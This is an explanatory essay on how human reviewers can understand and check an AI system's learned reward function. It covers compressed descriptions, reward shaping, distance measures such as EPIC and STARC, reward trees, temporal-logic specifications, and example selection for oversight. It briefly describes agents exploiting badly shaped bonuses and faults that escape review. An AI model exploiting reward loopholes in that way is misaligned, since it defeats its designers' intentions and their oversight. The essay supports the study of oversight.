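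Sanneman and colleagues suggest two reasons for that failure. Some people found the best route by luck even when the map was uninformative, and people in the colour experiment had to apply what they learned from the heat map to a separate grid. In the grid experiment, the heat map covered the same squares people had to cross.

The combined analysis also shows why a limit in bits won't work equally well for every format. With the grids, workload started at 80 points for a map with a single region and rose by about 34 points with each extra bit. In the colour experiment, it started at 156. By these estimates, a colour map that conveyed nothing took about as much work as a grid map with 2.3 bits. The two experiments had different participants, but some of the gap probably comes from the extra step between map and task, which the number of bits doesn't include.

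Low distortion did not guarantee a good understanding either. For a map with no distortion, the estimated feature-ranking score was only about 0.35 in both experiments, where 1 is a perfect match with the true ranking. The definition of distortion assumes that readers make the best possible prediction from each group, and real readers can do much worse.

A more basic obstacle for a reviewer is that the software needed the complete reward function to shorten it. The researchers supplied the true reward of every square and every colour. Nobody can do the same for a reward model, because nobody can list every possible answer. The reviewer could group a sample of answers, but the measured distortion would apply only to answers like those in the sample. Even sampling wouldn't work for the goals of a finished system, because there are no scores to sample.

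Sanneman and colleagues leave for future work the problem of making good groupings without the reward function. Even with the function, low distortion would only mean that the description matches what the system has learned to score highly, which may not be what people want.

### What can a description leave out at no cost?

Some details of a reward function don't change which behaviour is best. The simplest example is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. If the garden robot's rewards were ten times larger, the path would earn 60 and the short cut 70, and the robot would still take the short cut.

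In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that a designer can also add a certain kind of bonus without changing the best behaviour. The designer gives each situation a number, called its potential and written Φ, and the robot receives the change in potential whenever it moves from one situation to the next:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

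Here r is the original reward for taking action a in situation s and ending up in s′, and r′ is the new reward. The discount γ makes later rewards count for slightly less than earlier ones. Researchers call this potential-based shaping, and designers use it to guide a system while it learns.

Suppose a robot is three steps from its charger. It loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for arriving, so the direct route earns 7. If the potential is minus the number of steps remaining, and there is no discount, each step forward earns an extra point, which offsets the point lost, and each step back loses 2 points instead of 1. The direct route then earns 10, and a route with one step back earns 8 instead of 5. Every route to the charger gains exactly 3 points, because the bonuses and penalties cancel except for the potential at the start, so the best route stays the same.

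But the two versions read very differently. Someone who saw only the shaped version might conclude that the designer wanted to discourage walking backwards, when the original reward function just penalizes every step.

Bonuses that don't come from a potential can change the best behaviour. If the robot got a large bonus for each step forward and no penalty for stepping back, it might earn the most by walking back and forth forever. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in shaped rewards to such bonuses. They proved that any change other than rescaling and potential-based shaping might alter the best behaviour, unless the designer knows more about the world in which the system acts. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition even if the best behaviour only has to stay the same in a much smaller set of worlds.

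Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, used this freedom to make reward functions easier to read. Their program searched the shaped versions of a function for the simplest one. It measured simplicity in two ways, one favouring functions with few or small rewards and the other favouring functions whose rewards change little from one moment to the next. The program needs only the rewards that a function outputs, so it also works on neural networks.

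Jenner and Gleave first tried the program in a small grid world where only reaching a single square earned a reward. Shaping filled the grid with confusing numbers, but the program recovered something close to the original reward, even when the shaping was random. They judged the results from plots and did not test whether other people found the simpler versions easier to understand.

Learned reward functions were harder to clean up. The researchers trained some on simulated preferences and others on simulated demonstrations in the same grid worlds, and these were still hard to read after cleaning. In another task, where a car has to get up a hill, the learned functions became simpler but were still noisy. The program had removed hand-made shaping from the true reward in the car task without leaving such noise, so Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise probably shows real errors in what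 the system learned. If they are right, a reviewer should treat complexity that survives this cleaning as a possible fault in the objective, not just a problem of presentation.

Even a perfect simplification of this kind preserves only the best behaviour, which training may not find. Shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, so a system trained on the original function could act differently from one trained on the simplified version.

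A description can omit more if the world stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), defines a change that moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. If the garden robot slips on an icy path half the time, losing 10 points when it slips and gaining 10 when it doesn't, the average is 0, so a simpler function could give 0 for both outcomes. If the ice gets worse and the robot slips nine times in ten, the original function's average falls to −8, but the simpler function's average is still 0.

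This change also allows any reward at all for outcomes that can't happen. If no child ever enters the test garden, the description could omit the penalty for hitting a child. That omission would be lossless in the test garden but dangerous in a garden with children.

Whether an omission matters also depends on what the reviewer wants to know. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues give an exact condition for when data about a reward function are enough for a given purpose, which also applies to descriptions. A description is enough to answer a question if all the objectives that fit it give the same answer. For example, "flower beds have a negative weight" is not enough to predict the garden robot's route, because the robot takes the short cut if the weight is −5 and the path if it is −7.

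### How do other yardsticks compare?

Squared error can be misleading even as a measure of overall similarity. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that it can be very large for two reward functions that favour the same behaviour, such as a function and a rescaled copy of it. It can also be tiny for two functions that favour opposite behaviour, if all the rewards are close to zero. A distortion of 1.25 therefore means little unless the reader knows how widely the rewards vary.

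Another measure is how often the description and the objective agree about which of two options is better. This suits reward models, which learn from preference pairs. Sanneman and Shah proposed a similar test for people, in which they would choose between possible robot routes and be scored on the percentage they got right.

Another alternative is regret, the reward lost by acting on the description instead of the real objective. The table shows both measures for the eight squares. Where a description puts two squares in the same group, the reader guesses which is better. Regret is the average reward a robot loses by going to a random square in the group with the highest average reward.

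| Description | Bits | Squared error | Pairs in the right order | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 0 | 5.25 | 50% | 3.5 |
| Odd and even | 1 | 5 | 57% | 3 |
| Two groups of neighbours | 1 | 1.25 | 79% | 1.5 |
| Four groups of neighbours | 2 | 0.25 | 93% | 0.5 |
| All eight squares | 3 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

All three measures of loss rank the descriptions in the same order here, but they can differ widely in other cases. For example, a description of 100 squares worth 1 to 100 points might rank them all correctly except for putting the worst square at the top. It would get 98% of pairs right, but a robot that acted on it would go to the worst square.

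Now suppose a description puts the best square at the top and ranks the other 99 in reverse. It orders only 2% of pairs correctly, but the regret is zero because the robot still goes to the best square. If something blocked that square, the robot would go to the worst one. Low regret in one setting may therefore reveal little about regret in another.

High agreement on a test set is especially risky to rely on when a system will train on the objective. Training pushes the system towards the answers that score highest, and these may be unlike any in the test set. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on test accuracy when evaluating a learned reward function, and it applies equally to a description of one. Agreement also gives every pair of answers equal weight, so misranking two nearly equal answers counts as much as misranking a harmless answer and a dangerous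 one.

For preference datasets, a developer may instead measure how much of a black-box model's improvement over guessing the description keeps. If guessing predicts 50% of people's choices, a reward model predicts 75% and a short list of principles predicts 65%, the list keeps 15 of the model's 25 percentage points of improvement, or 60%. This helps show whether a short list can explain people's choices, because it accounts for those that even the full model can't predict.

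This measure is less helpful for finding out what the reward model has learned. Suppose the list and the model each predict 75% of people's choices correctly. The list then captures 100% of the gain, but if the two are never wrong about the same pair, they disagree on half the pairs. A reviewer could see a perfect score and still have a poor description of the model.

Regret is closer to what a reviewer cares about, but measuring it usually means training a system and watching what it does. This takes a lot of computation, and a bad result could come from the training rather than the reward function. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, which compares reward functions directly and is unaffected by rescaling and potential-based shaping. In its experiments, the EPIC distance between a learned reward function and the true one predicted how well a system trained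 on the learned function would do, even in new environments.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues argue that EPIC's guarantee is too weak because it depends on the size of the numbers in the reward function, not on how much the system's behaviour can change its total reward. Their family of measures, STARC, first removes potential-based shaping and differences in how reward is divided between an action's outcomes. It then puts both reward functions on the same scale and measures the distance between them, which is zero exactly when they rank all possible behaviours in the same order.

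If a system changes its behaviour in a way that one reward function scores as an improvement, the STARC distance also limits how much worse the change can be according to the other function. That loss, as a share of the largest possible loss, can't exceed a fixed multiple of the distance. When the distance is large, some such change is guaranteed to cause a substantial loss.

The researchers compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random worlds. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a version of STARC that measured distance the same way. Their proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions, and the measure was less exact in a simulated robot-arm task with continuous movement. There, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped copy was about 0.90, although the true distance was zero. The estimate for the opposite reward function was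 1.71. The estimates still ranked the four reward functions tested in the expected order of distance from the true one, but a reviewer who saw only the 0.90 might reject a perfectly faithful description.

A STARC distance also doesn't identify which behaviour would go wrong, so a reviewer who wants to repair the objective would still have to find the fault. It can only compare two sets of scores, and a description in words has no scores until a person or a model applies it to particular cases. The distance would then include any mistakes they made.

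## What is lost when an objective is written as rules?

Exact rules avoid mistakes of this kind, at least when a computer applies them, because the same case always gets the same result. A reviewer might receive a decision tree, which assigns a reward to each situation, or a temporal logic formula, which states what must always or eventually happen.

### Trees that assign rewards

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. A small one for the garden robot might first test whether the robot has just stepped into a flower bed. If it has, the reward is −6 (−1 for the step and −5 for the bed). If it hasn't, the tree then tests whether the robot has just delivered a parcel, and the reward is 19 if it has and −1 if it hasn't. The end points that hold the rewards are called leaves, and this tree has three.

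*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) showed how to learn such a tree from preferences. People compare pairs of recorded runs, and a program gives each run an overall score that fits their choices. The comparisons don't identify which moments of a run earned the score, so the program divides it equally among them. The reward at a leaf is the average share of the moments that end up there.

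Suppose two runs last ten steps each and score 10 and 0. Each step's share of the score is 1 in the first run and 0 in the second. If six steps from the first run and two from the second reach the same leaf, its reward is their average share, 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. The program keeps adding the tests that best separate high shares from low ones, then prunes the tree, with a penalty for every leaf it keeps.

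The finished tree replaces a neural network as the reward function, so someone who reads the tree reads the whole learned objective rather than a summary. But a small tree may fit people's preferences less well than a network would.

### How much accuracy did the trees give up?

Bewley and Lecue tested their method on four simulated control tasks, with about 600 comparisons for each. At first, a program made the comparisons using the task's original reward function. In two tasks, agents trained on the resulting trees did as well as an agent with the original reward, and in the other two they did slightly worse. When 62 people supplied the comparisons instead, the method failed on two of the four tasks.

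In one of the failures, a car had to drive to a goal. The tree gave its highest reward for getting close to the goal, but it also penalised leaving a narrow corridor and gave some reward for facing away from the goal. Bewley and Lecue traced the corridor rule to the recorded runs. The car always started facing right, and in most of the runs that reached the goal, it drove straight ahead. Every moment spent in the corridor had received an equal share of the credit.

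Those tests didn't include a neural network for comparison, but Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) added one in *Reward Learning with Trees*. They used three simulated aircraft tasks and 1,000 comparisons, again from a program that knew the true reward. The trees had about 20 leaves. The table gives the median regret over ten repeats, scaled so that 0 means an agent did as well as one with direct access to the true reward, and 1 means it did no better than random behaviour.

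| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow another aircraft | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase a turning aircraft | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 |

The trees lost between 4 and 12 percentage points on this scale. (The negative figure means that training on the learned reward worked slightly better than training on the true one.) In two of the tasks, following and landing, the trees predicted which run the program preferred better than the networks did. As with the 100 squares, better agreement about pairs does not always mean lower regret.

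Images are harder. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) uses grid worlds in which every square shows a handwritten digit that is also its reward. Each test in the paper's decision trees gives a probability of branching left or right. The predicted reward is either the average of all the leaves, weighted by their probabilities, or the value of the single most probable leaf. Only the single-leaf version lets a reader trace a reward back through a few definite decisions. The table shows how often each version ranked new pairs of runs correctly.

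| Digits in the grid | Single-leaf tree | Blended tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 94.1% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| 0 to 9 | 81.8% | 90.8% | 92.4% |

With all ten digits, using a tree lost less than two points, and making it traceable lost another nine. Even then, Kalra and Brown admit that they found it hard to work out exactly how this deeper tree sorted the digits. On two Atari video games, where the input is the screen, the traceable trees did much worse. Agents trained on the better of two such trees typically scored about 17 in Breakout and 64 in Beam Rider, compared with 49 and 255 for agents trained on a neural network.

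In return, some faults were visible before anyone trained an agent. One of Kalra and Brown's tasks was to balance a pole on a moving cart while keeping the cart within a set stretch of track. The tree had four leaves and tested almost only the pole's angle. In the training data, the pole had usually fallen long before the cart left the track, so the comparisons contained little evidence that the cart's position mattered. From the usual starting point, an agent trained on the traceable version of the tree scored a perfect 200. When it started at the edge of the permitted track, it averaged about 8, while an agent with the true reward averaged 172. The neural network had the same fault, but Kalra and Brown could find it only by training an agent and watching it fail.

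It is less clear that an outside reviewer would have spotted the fault. A missing rule revealed it, and Kalra and Brown knew which rule should have been there because they had written the true reward. The researchers in all three projects read their own trees, and none tested whether other people could find the faults.

### When many weak considerations add up

Bewley and colleagues noticed that their trees lagged furthest behind in the task with the simplest true reward, a weighted sum. They suggest that the gap narrows as the objective becomes less like a sum, but three tasks are too few to establish this.

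There is good reason to expect this, because each test in their trees concerns one feature, so a trade-off between features takes many tests to write down. The garden robot's exchange rate of five steps per flower bed fits in one short formula. A tree would have to test whether a short cut crosses one bed and saves more than five steps, then whether it crosses two beds and saves more than ten, with new leaves for each extra bed.

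Objectives that add up many weak considerations are even harder to write as rules. Suppose an objective compares two answers on 11 counts, such as accuracy, tone and length. Each count is one vote, and the answer with more votes wins. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) prove in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a decision tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves to compute an exact majority of d votes, where d is odd. That is at least 32 leaves for 11 votes and 32,768 for 31.

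The proof is short. Take any leaf where the verdict is A. The tests on the way to it must have found at least (d + 1)/2 votes for A, since otherwise the untested votes could all go to B and reverse the result. At most (d − 1)/2 votes remain untested, so the leaf covers no more than 2^((d−1)/2) of the possible combinations of votes. A wins in exactly half of all combinations, or 2^(d−1) of them, so the number of leaves for A alone is at least

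2^(d−1) ÷ 2^((d−1)/2) = 2^((d−1)/2)

This is only a lower limit. With 11 votes, a tree can't stop until one side has six, and 924 sequences of votes end that way, so the tree needs 924 leaves. A developer could shorten it by counting only the first few votes. The table shows how often the shorter tree would agree with the full majority if every vote were independent and equally likely to go either way.

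| Votes counted | Leaves | Agreement with the majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 6 | 69% |
| 5 | 20 | 75% |
| 7 | 70 | 81% |
| 9 | 252 | 88% |
| 11 | 924 | 100% |

At 20 leaves, about the size of the aircraft trees, this tree would give the wrong verdict in a quarter of cases.

A fixed order of priority needs far fewer leaves. The tree tests the most important consideration first, stops if that consideration favours A or B, and moves to the next if it doesn't apply. Each consideration takes one leaf for A and one for B, and a final leaf covers the case where none applies. A tree for d considerations therefore has 2d + 1 leaves, or 23 for 11 considerations and 63 for 31.

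A limit on size therefore pushes a tree towards letting the first rule that applies decide the outcome, whether or not the objective works that way. Clifford and colleagues suggest this may be one reason single trees did worse than a simple majority vote in their experiments with preference datasets.

If such a tree first tests whether one answer is more accurate, a reviewer could wrongly conclude that accuracy always comes first, and approve the objective because of a safeguard it doesn't have. In the objective itself, accuracy might be one vote among 11, so a false answer could win by being confident, polite and well formatted.

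An additive objective is better written as a tally, with one line for each consideration and its weight. Eleven lines would describe the 11 votes exactly. The reader would still have to add up the weights, which is what people find hard about weighted sums.

### Rules about what happens over time

Temporal logic describes whole courses of behaviour. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain its main terms. "Always" means at this moment and every later one, and "eventually" means now or at some later moment. "Until" requires one thing to stay true up to the moment when another becomes true. They give the example of a robot in an office building, whose instructions come to

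□◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂ ∧ □(busy ⇒ ¬C) ∧ ◇B

Here □ is "always", ◇ is "eventually", ∧ is "and", ⇒ is "implies" and ¬ is "not". The letters stand for the robot being in the first office, the second office, the conference room and the break room. "Always eventually" means the robot will visit an office again, however long it has been running. The robot must keep returning to both offices, stay out of the conference room when that room is busy, and visit the break room at least once.

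Such a formula separates acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour, but it doesn't rank acceptable behaviours. A robot that visits the break room today and one that gets there in ten years both satisfy it. Signal temporal logic, an extension for measured quantities, can express deadlines and thresholds, such as "within 30 steps" or "more than two metres away". It can also score the margin by which a run meets or breaks the rules, although that score may not match what anyone cares about.

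Programs can learn these formulas from examples of behaviour, and the programs' inventors often describe the formulas as easy for people to interpret. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims and found that none had tested them on anyone but the authors.

### Can people check exact rules?

Siu and colleagues ran the missing test with 62 people, some of them experts in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Participants saw a small map for a game of capture the flag and a set of rules for the blue team's movements. Blue won by bringing the flag home without running into any red players, who never moved. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win.

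Suppose the rules require blue to bring the flag home within 30 steps and to avoid red players for the first 20. Many plans that obey these rules would win, but a plan that runs into a red player at step 25 also obeys them, so the specification is invalid.

Each person judged 30 cases from a pool of 60. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan would satisfy it and still lose. The rules appeared as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree whose tests came from the formula.

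Participants averaged 45% correct, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%, and answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half the specifications were valid.

Participants were biased towards approval. They answered correctly more than half the time when a specification was valid, but less than half the time when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although the question was about every plan. Some of the gap may also come from the marking, because a participant who noticed a fault but chose the wrong kind would have been marked wrong. When reviewing an objective, wrongly approving a specification is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the review exists to catch faulty specifications.

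Participants were slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but the difference was too small to help distinguish good judgements from bad ones in practice. The 13 who were familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better overall, but they were highly confident, and no less so when they were wrong. A second opinion from an expert could therefore increase confidence more than it improves accuracy.

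Participants preferred the English text, and several said it helped to see what the symbols meant, but the format made no significant difference to how well they judged the specifications. The main difficulty was therefore thinking through everything the rules allowed, rather than reading unfamiliar notation. Longer and more deeply nested rules weren't significantly harder, but even the longest had only 49 symbols, and errors trended slightly upward with complexity.

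### Does practice with the rules help?

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people explore the rules before judging them. They used a simpler game, in which blue had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player. Fifty-five people completed the experiment, with ten cases each. This time the only answers were valid and invalid, so guessing would score 50%.

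A control group only read the rules and answered. The other participants had to draw paths first, a method educators call active learning. They needed three paths that obeyed the rules and won to answer "valid", or one that obeyed the rules and lost to answer "invalid". Some of them also got feedback from software, which rejected any path that broke the rules.

| Group | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
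| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than guessing, but the differences in accuracy between them were not significant. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time for no clear gain. An experiment of this size could have missed a small benefit, and participants had only one session, whereas active learning in schools and universities often runs for a whole term. Scores were higher than in the 2023 experiment, but this doesn't show progress, because the game and the number of possible answers had changed.

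The bias towards approval did not reappear. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications, so it would be wrong to treat the bias as a fixed feature of how people read rules.

Without feedback, about a third of the paths participants drew broke the rules they were meant to follow, so some participants had misunderstood the rules. But when people wrongly approved a faulty specification, their paths were especially likely to satisfy it. They understood the rules well enough to follow them but missed the losing path that also satisfied them. Hurley and colleagues think that drawing a few paths may have fixed people's attention on those paths.

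One participant took the better approach of imagining that the robot wanted to lose and looking for a way it could do so within the rules. Hurley and colleagues wonder whether people who search for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and compliance officers, would do better than experts in logic. The experiment didn't require participants to have that kind of training, so the idea remains untested.

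### Leaving the checking to a machine

Defenders of formal rules can reply that software should do this work instead of people. As Manganaris and colleagues explain, a model checker explores every possible course of events in a model of the system and either confirms that all of them satisfy the specification or produces one that doesn't. For systems too large to explore completely, falsification software searches for a counterexample, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the system satisfies the specification.

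This is a strong reply to the experiments as they stand. To mark the answers, the researchers had defined winning exactly, so a program could have judged every case in both games. But Hurley and colleagues meant the game to stand in for aims that are harder to define, such as telling a robot to watch out for cyclists.

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a system against its stated requirements, from validation, which checks whether meeting those requirements would give people what they need. Machines can do much of the verification, but validation stays with the reviewer because a program can't compare a rule with an intention that nobody has written down. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a dissertation on robots that follow spoken or written requests, notes this limit in its own method, where a formal specification can faithfully preserve an interpretation the user didn't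 intend.

In the aircraft chase, the true reward penalised flying below an altitude of 50 and favoured a distance of 20 from the other aircraft. One learned tree, with 17 leaves, had the altitude rule right but missed the distance rule, since the smallest distance in any of its tests was 43.3. A computer could easily prove that the tree gives a low reward below an altitude of 50, but it would detect the missing distance rule only if someone had first specified that a distance of 20 was best.

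Software can still make validation easier. Hurley and colleagues suggest that it could pick out runs that only just satisfy the rules, since a specification is most likely to differ from the intention in these cases. The reviewer would then judge particular runs instead of imagining all the runs that a formula permits. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) goes further and presents a system whose users label runs and answer questions in ordinary language, without ever having to read the formula.

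## What is lost when examples stand in for the objective?

A reviewer who judges particular runs can see what a system does, but has to infer its objective. People do this with each other. If a neighbour walks ten minutes out of her way to avoid a street, you guess that something about the street bothers her. Inverse reinforcement learning formalises this guess. It assumes that the observed behaviour is the best available for some objective, and searches for reward functions under which that is true.

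Behaviour can reveal a problem that isn't in the reward function, such as the shield-gathering agent's odd habit. But a handful of runs is usually consistent with many objectives, and may not include the run that would reveal a problem.

### Two robots that behave alike

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) uses the example of a delivery robot that loses 1 point for every step and 3 for a patch of mud. If the robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud, an observer who doesn't know the penalties can conclude that the penalty for mud is at least that of two steps. When the robot later goes through a patch because avoiding it would take four extra steps, the observer can also conclude that the penalty is at most that of four.

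Any penalty between two and four steps per patch fits both runs. One robot could have a penalty of 2.5 steps and another a penalty of 3.5. On a grid without diagonal moves, a detour always adds an even number of steps, so both robots would accept a detour of two steps, refuse one of four, and make the same choice at every patch.

Now suppose the direct route crosses two patches, and going round them takes six extra steps. The first robot's objective penalizes crossing both patches as much as five extra steps, so it walks through, while the second robot's penalizes it as much as seven, so it goes round. A reviewer could watch a thousand runs with single patches and still be unable to tell the two robots apart.

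The ambiguity is worse when a feature never comes up in the examples. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a self-driving car on an empty highway. The car keeps to its lane and drives at the speed limit however it weighs efficiency against distance from other cars, so watching it there for longer wouldn't reveal that weighting.

Participants in Lee and colleagues' experiments knew which features mattered and only had to infer the weights, but the reviewer of a language model's reward model has no list of features. Many more objectives therefore fit the examples, including some that depend on a feature the reviewer hasn't thought of, like the coin that always lay at the end of the level.

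### Choosing examples for a human learner

A program that knows the true weights can look for examples that rule out the wrong ones. Huang and colleagues describe the observer's beliefs with Bayes' rule:

P(w | examples) ∝ P(w) × P(example 1 | w) × P(example 2 | w) × …

Here w is one possible list of weights, and P(w) is how likely the observer thought it was before seeing any examples. For each example, the observer multiplies this probability by the chance of seeing that behaviour if w were correct. For an observer who reasons exactly, that chance is zero whenever some other behaviour would have scored even slightly better under w.

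Such an observer would have needed only one example of the simulated car, because every other set of weights the researchers considered led to a slightly different path in that situation. People can't measure paths that precisely, so the researchers also modelled less exact observers, including one who rules out an objective only if its best path looks clearly different from the path on the screen. For each kind of observer, a program repeatedly added the example that most increased the observer's belief in the true weights. It could choose up to ten examples, and chose between one and eight.

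The researchers recruited 191 people and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. After watching the examples, participants saw six new traffic situations and chose which of four paths matched the car's driving style. Confident correct answers scored highest, and confident wrong answers scored lowest.

Showing more examples did not in itself help (the correlation with performance was 0.03). Examples chosen for the observer who compares paths by eye worked better than the single example chosen for an exact reasoner (p = 0.025). But that observer was the best of five inexact models, and selecting it using the same data exaggerates its advantage. The researchers then showed eight random examples to another 33 people and kept the data from 28. The chosen examples did better than the random ones, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.23).

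An incomplete set of examples can be worse than none. The car sometimes merged in front of another car and sometimes behind it. People who had seen only one of these tended to assume that the car always merged that way, and they did worse on the other kind of merge than people who had seen no merging at all.

Huang and colleagues responded by adding examples until the set covered every driving strategy. They recruited 63 more people, kept 53, and divided them between this fuller set and a random set with the same coverage. The fuller set worked better than the original random examples, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), without correcting for the number of comparisons. Random examples with full coverage were not reliably better than the original random ones (p = 0.16).

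### When a surprising example helps

People learn most from an example that contradicts what they expected, so Lee and colleagues had their program track those expectations. It drew a sample of weights the person might have in mind, worked out what the person would then expect the robot to do, and showed the run that ruled out the most remaining possibilities. For instance, after the first detour round the mud, someone might expect the robot to avoid mud at any cost, and watching it walk straight through would correct that.

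The researchers kept 212 of the experiment's 216 participants. Each participant watched five runs in two simulated worlds and seven in a third, then predicted the robot's best route in 18 new cases. The baseline was an earlier selection method rather than random runs. It considered only what would happen if the robot changed a single move, such as stepping into the mud and then carrying on sensibly.

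| Test cases | Earlier method | Surprising examples |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% correct | 83% correct |
| Hard | 37% correct | 44% correct |

Overall, the two methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.49), and people reported more mental effort with the surprising examples. In theory, both sets of examples left the same range of possible weights, so a perfect reasoner would have learned the same amount from either. Measuring the information in the examples therefore could not have predicted who would do better on which cases.

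Lee, Simmons and Admoni suspected that some early examples were too surprising to absorb, so in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) they had the program test people after each short lesson by asking them to predict a new run. If people got it wrong, the program showed them the right answer and a simpler example of the point they had missed, then tested them again.

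The study included 204 of the 206 people recruited. Those who had the full cycle of tests and extra examples lost 43% less reward on the final predictions than those who watched a fixed set of examples (0.24 against 0.42, p = 0.027). Most of the benefit came from the harder of two simulated worlds. The typical number of examples and tests was the same for both groups. Yet the groups rated their own understanding similarly, so a reviewer who has watched a fixed set may not realise that a test would have exposed a misunderstanding.

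Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, also diagnose misunderstandings from what people do, but correct them in words. In their grid example, one corner is worth 10 points and another 100. If someone heads for the 10-point corner, the program infers that they probably don't know about the 100-point corner and tells them about it. The method assumes that the person is acting sensibly on incomplete knowledge and that the program has the complete reward function.

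All of these teaching methods need the true weights, so they suit an objective that somebody can already write down and a reviewer could simply read. In an experiment by Sanneman and Shah, the two approaches that best supported understanding both described the reward function itself, although in 2021 they had expected showing behaviour to work better than showing features once an objective became complex. A reviewer may do better with both a description and examples, since Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Sukkerd and colleagues in which people seemed to understand a robot's behaviour better when examples accompanied the numbers.

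### Clips of the decisions that matter most

Another approach needs only the system's own predictions of future reward. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compared it to the clips that scouts watch to judge an athlete. Their program ran an agent through 50 games of Pac-Man and looked for the moments when its choice of move made the most difference:

importance(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

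As before, Q is the future reward the agent expects. A moment is unimportant if every move leads to much the same score, and worth showing if one move leads to a bonus and another into a ghost. The program kept the five most important moments, each with the moves around it, 40 in all.

Forty participants watched clips of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a bonus if they picked the better one. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with the clips the program selected as with random ones, and 12 times as high as with the first five clips of a game. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high with the selected clips as with random ones, and 5.2 times as high with a version of the program that avoided clips of similar moments. If people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, for instance, odds 3.1 times as high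 would mean they chose correctly about 82% of the time.

These gains are larger and clearer than those in the driving experiment, but the question was easier. Participants had to say which agent played better, and they already knew what counted as a good score. They did not have to work out the agent's objective or judge whether it was the right one.

Their confidence was also a poor measure of how well they chose. In one comparison in the first experiment, people chose better with the selected clips than with random ones but felt no surer of their choice. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it has left out.

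A more serious problem for a reviewer is that the program's measure of importance makes a harm look unimportant when the objective ignores it, so the clips will tend to leave it out. Suppose a hedgehog is asleep on the garden robot's path, and the reward function doesn't mention hedgehogs. Driving over it earns 6 points, and going round takes two extra steps and earns 4. If those are the only options, the moment has an importance of 2 and would lose its place in the clips to almost any decision about a parcel.

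Amir and Amir recognise a similar problem, that a poorly performing agent may fail to identify the moments people would consider important. They propose combining the judgements of several agents, which would help if at least one agent had learned to give weight to hedgehogs.

Clips can also hide differences between systems. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability may act alike at the moments both rate as important, and so produce similar summaries. It proposes showing situations in which the agents disagree. A developer could use this to compare a new version of a system with an old one, but a fault that both versions share would never appear as a disagreement.

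### Fifty hours to see a rare fault

Random examples don't depend on anyone's idea of what is important, but they take a long time to reveal anything rare. If a behaviour occurs in one case out of 1,000, the chance that n random examples include it at least once is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer would need to watch 2,995 randomly chosen examples. At a minute each, that would take about 50 hours, and a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 cases would take about 500. Reading a whole preference dataset takes longer still. These figures assume that the reviewer always recognises the fault on seeing it. A reviewer who recognises it only half the time would need about 100 hours instead of 50.

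A reviewer who finds nothing in 3,000 examples has fairly good evidence that the behaviour is rarer than one in 1,000. But a system that answers a million questions a day could still produce a one-in-10,000 fault a hundred times daily. The calculation also assumes that the examples come from the same mixture of cases as real use. If a behaviour depends on a condition that never occurs in the examples, reviewing more of them will not reveal it.

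A good selector greatly reduces the work. Suppose a program flags 1% of cases as suspicious, and these include every instance of the one-in-1,000 fault. One flagged case in ten then shows the fault, and reviewing 29 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing it. The review takes half an hour instead of 50 hours. But if the program flags the wrong 1%, the reviewer could go through every flagged case without seeing the fault.

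Choosing examples requires knowing roughly what to look for. Huang and colleagues could require full coverage because they had already sorted the traffic situations into types, each with two possible strategies. Nobody has a comparable list of the requests a language model might get and the ways it might answer them.

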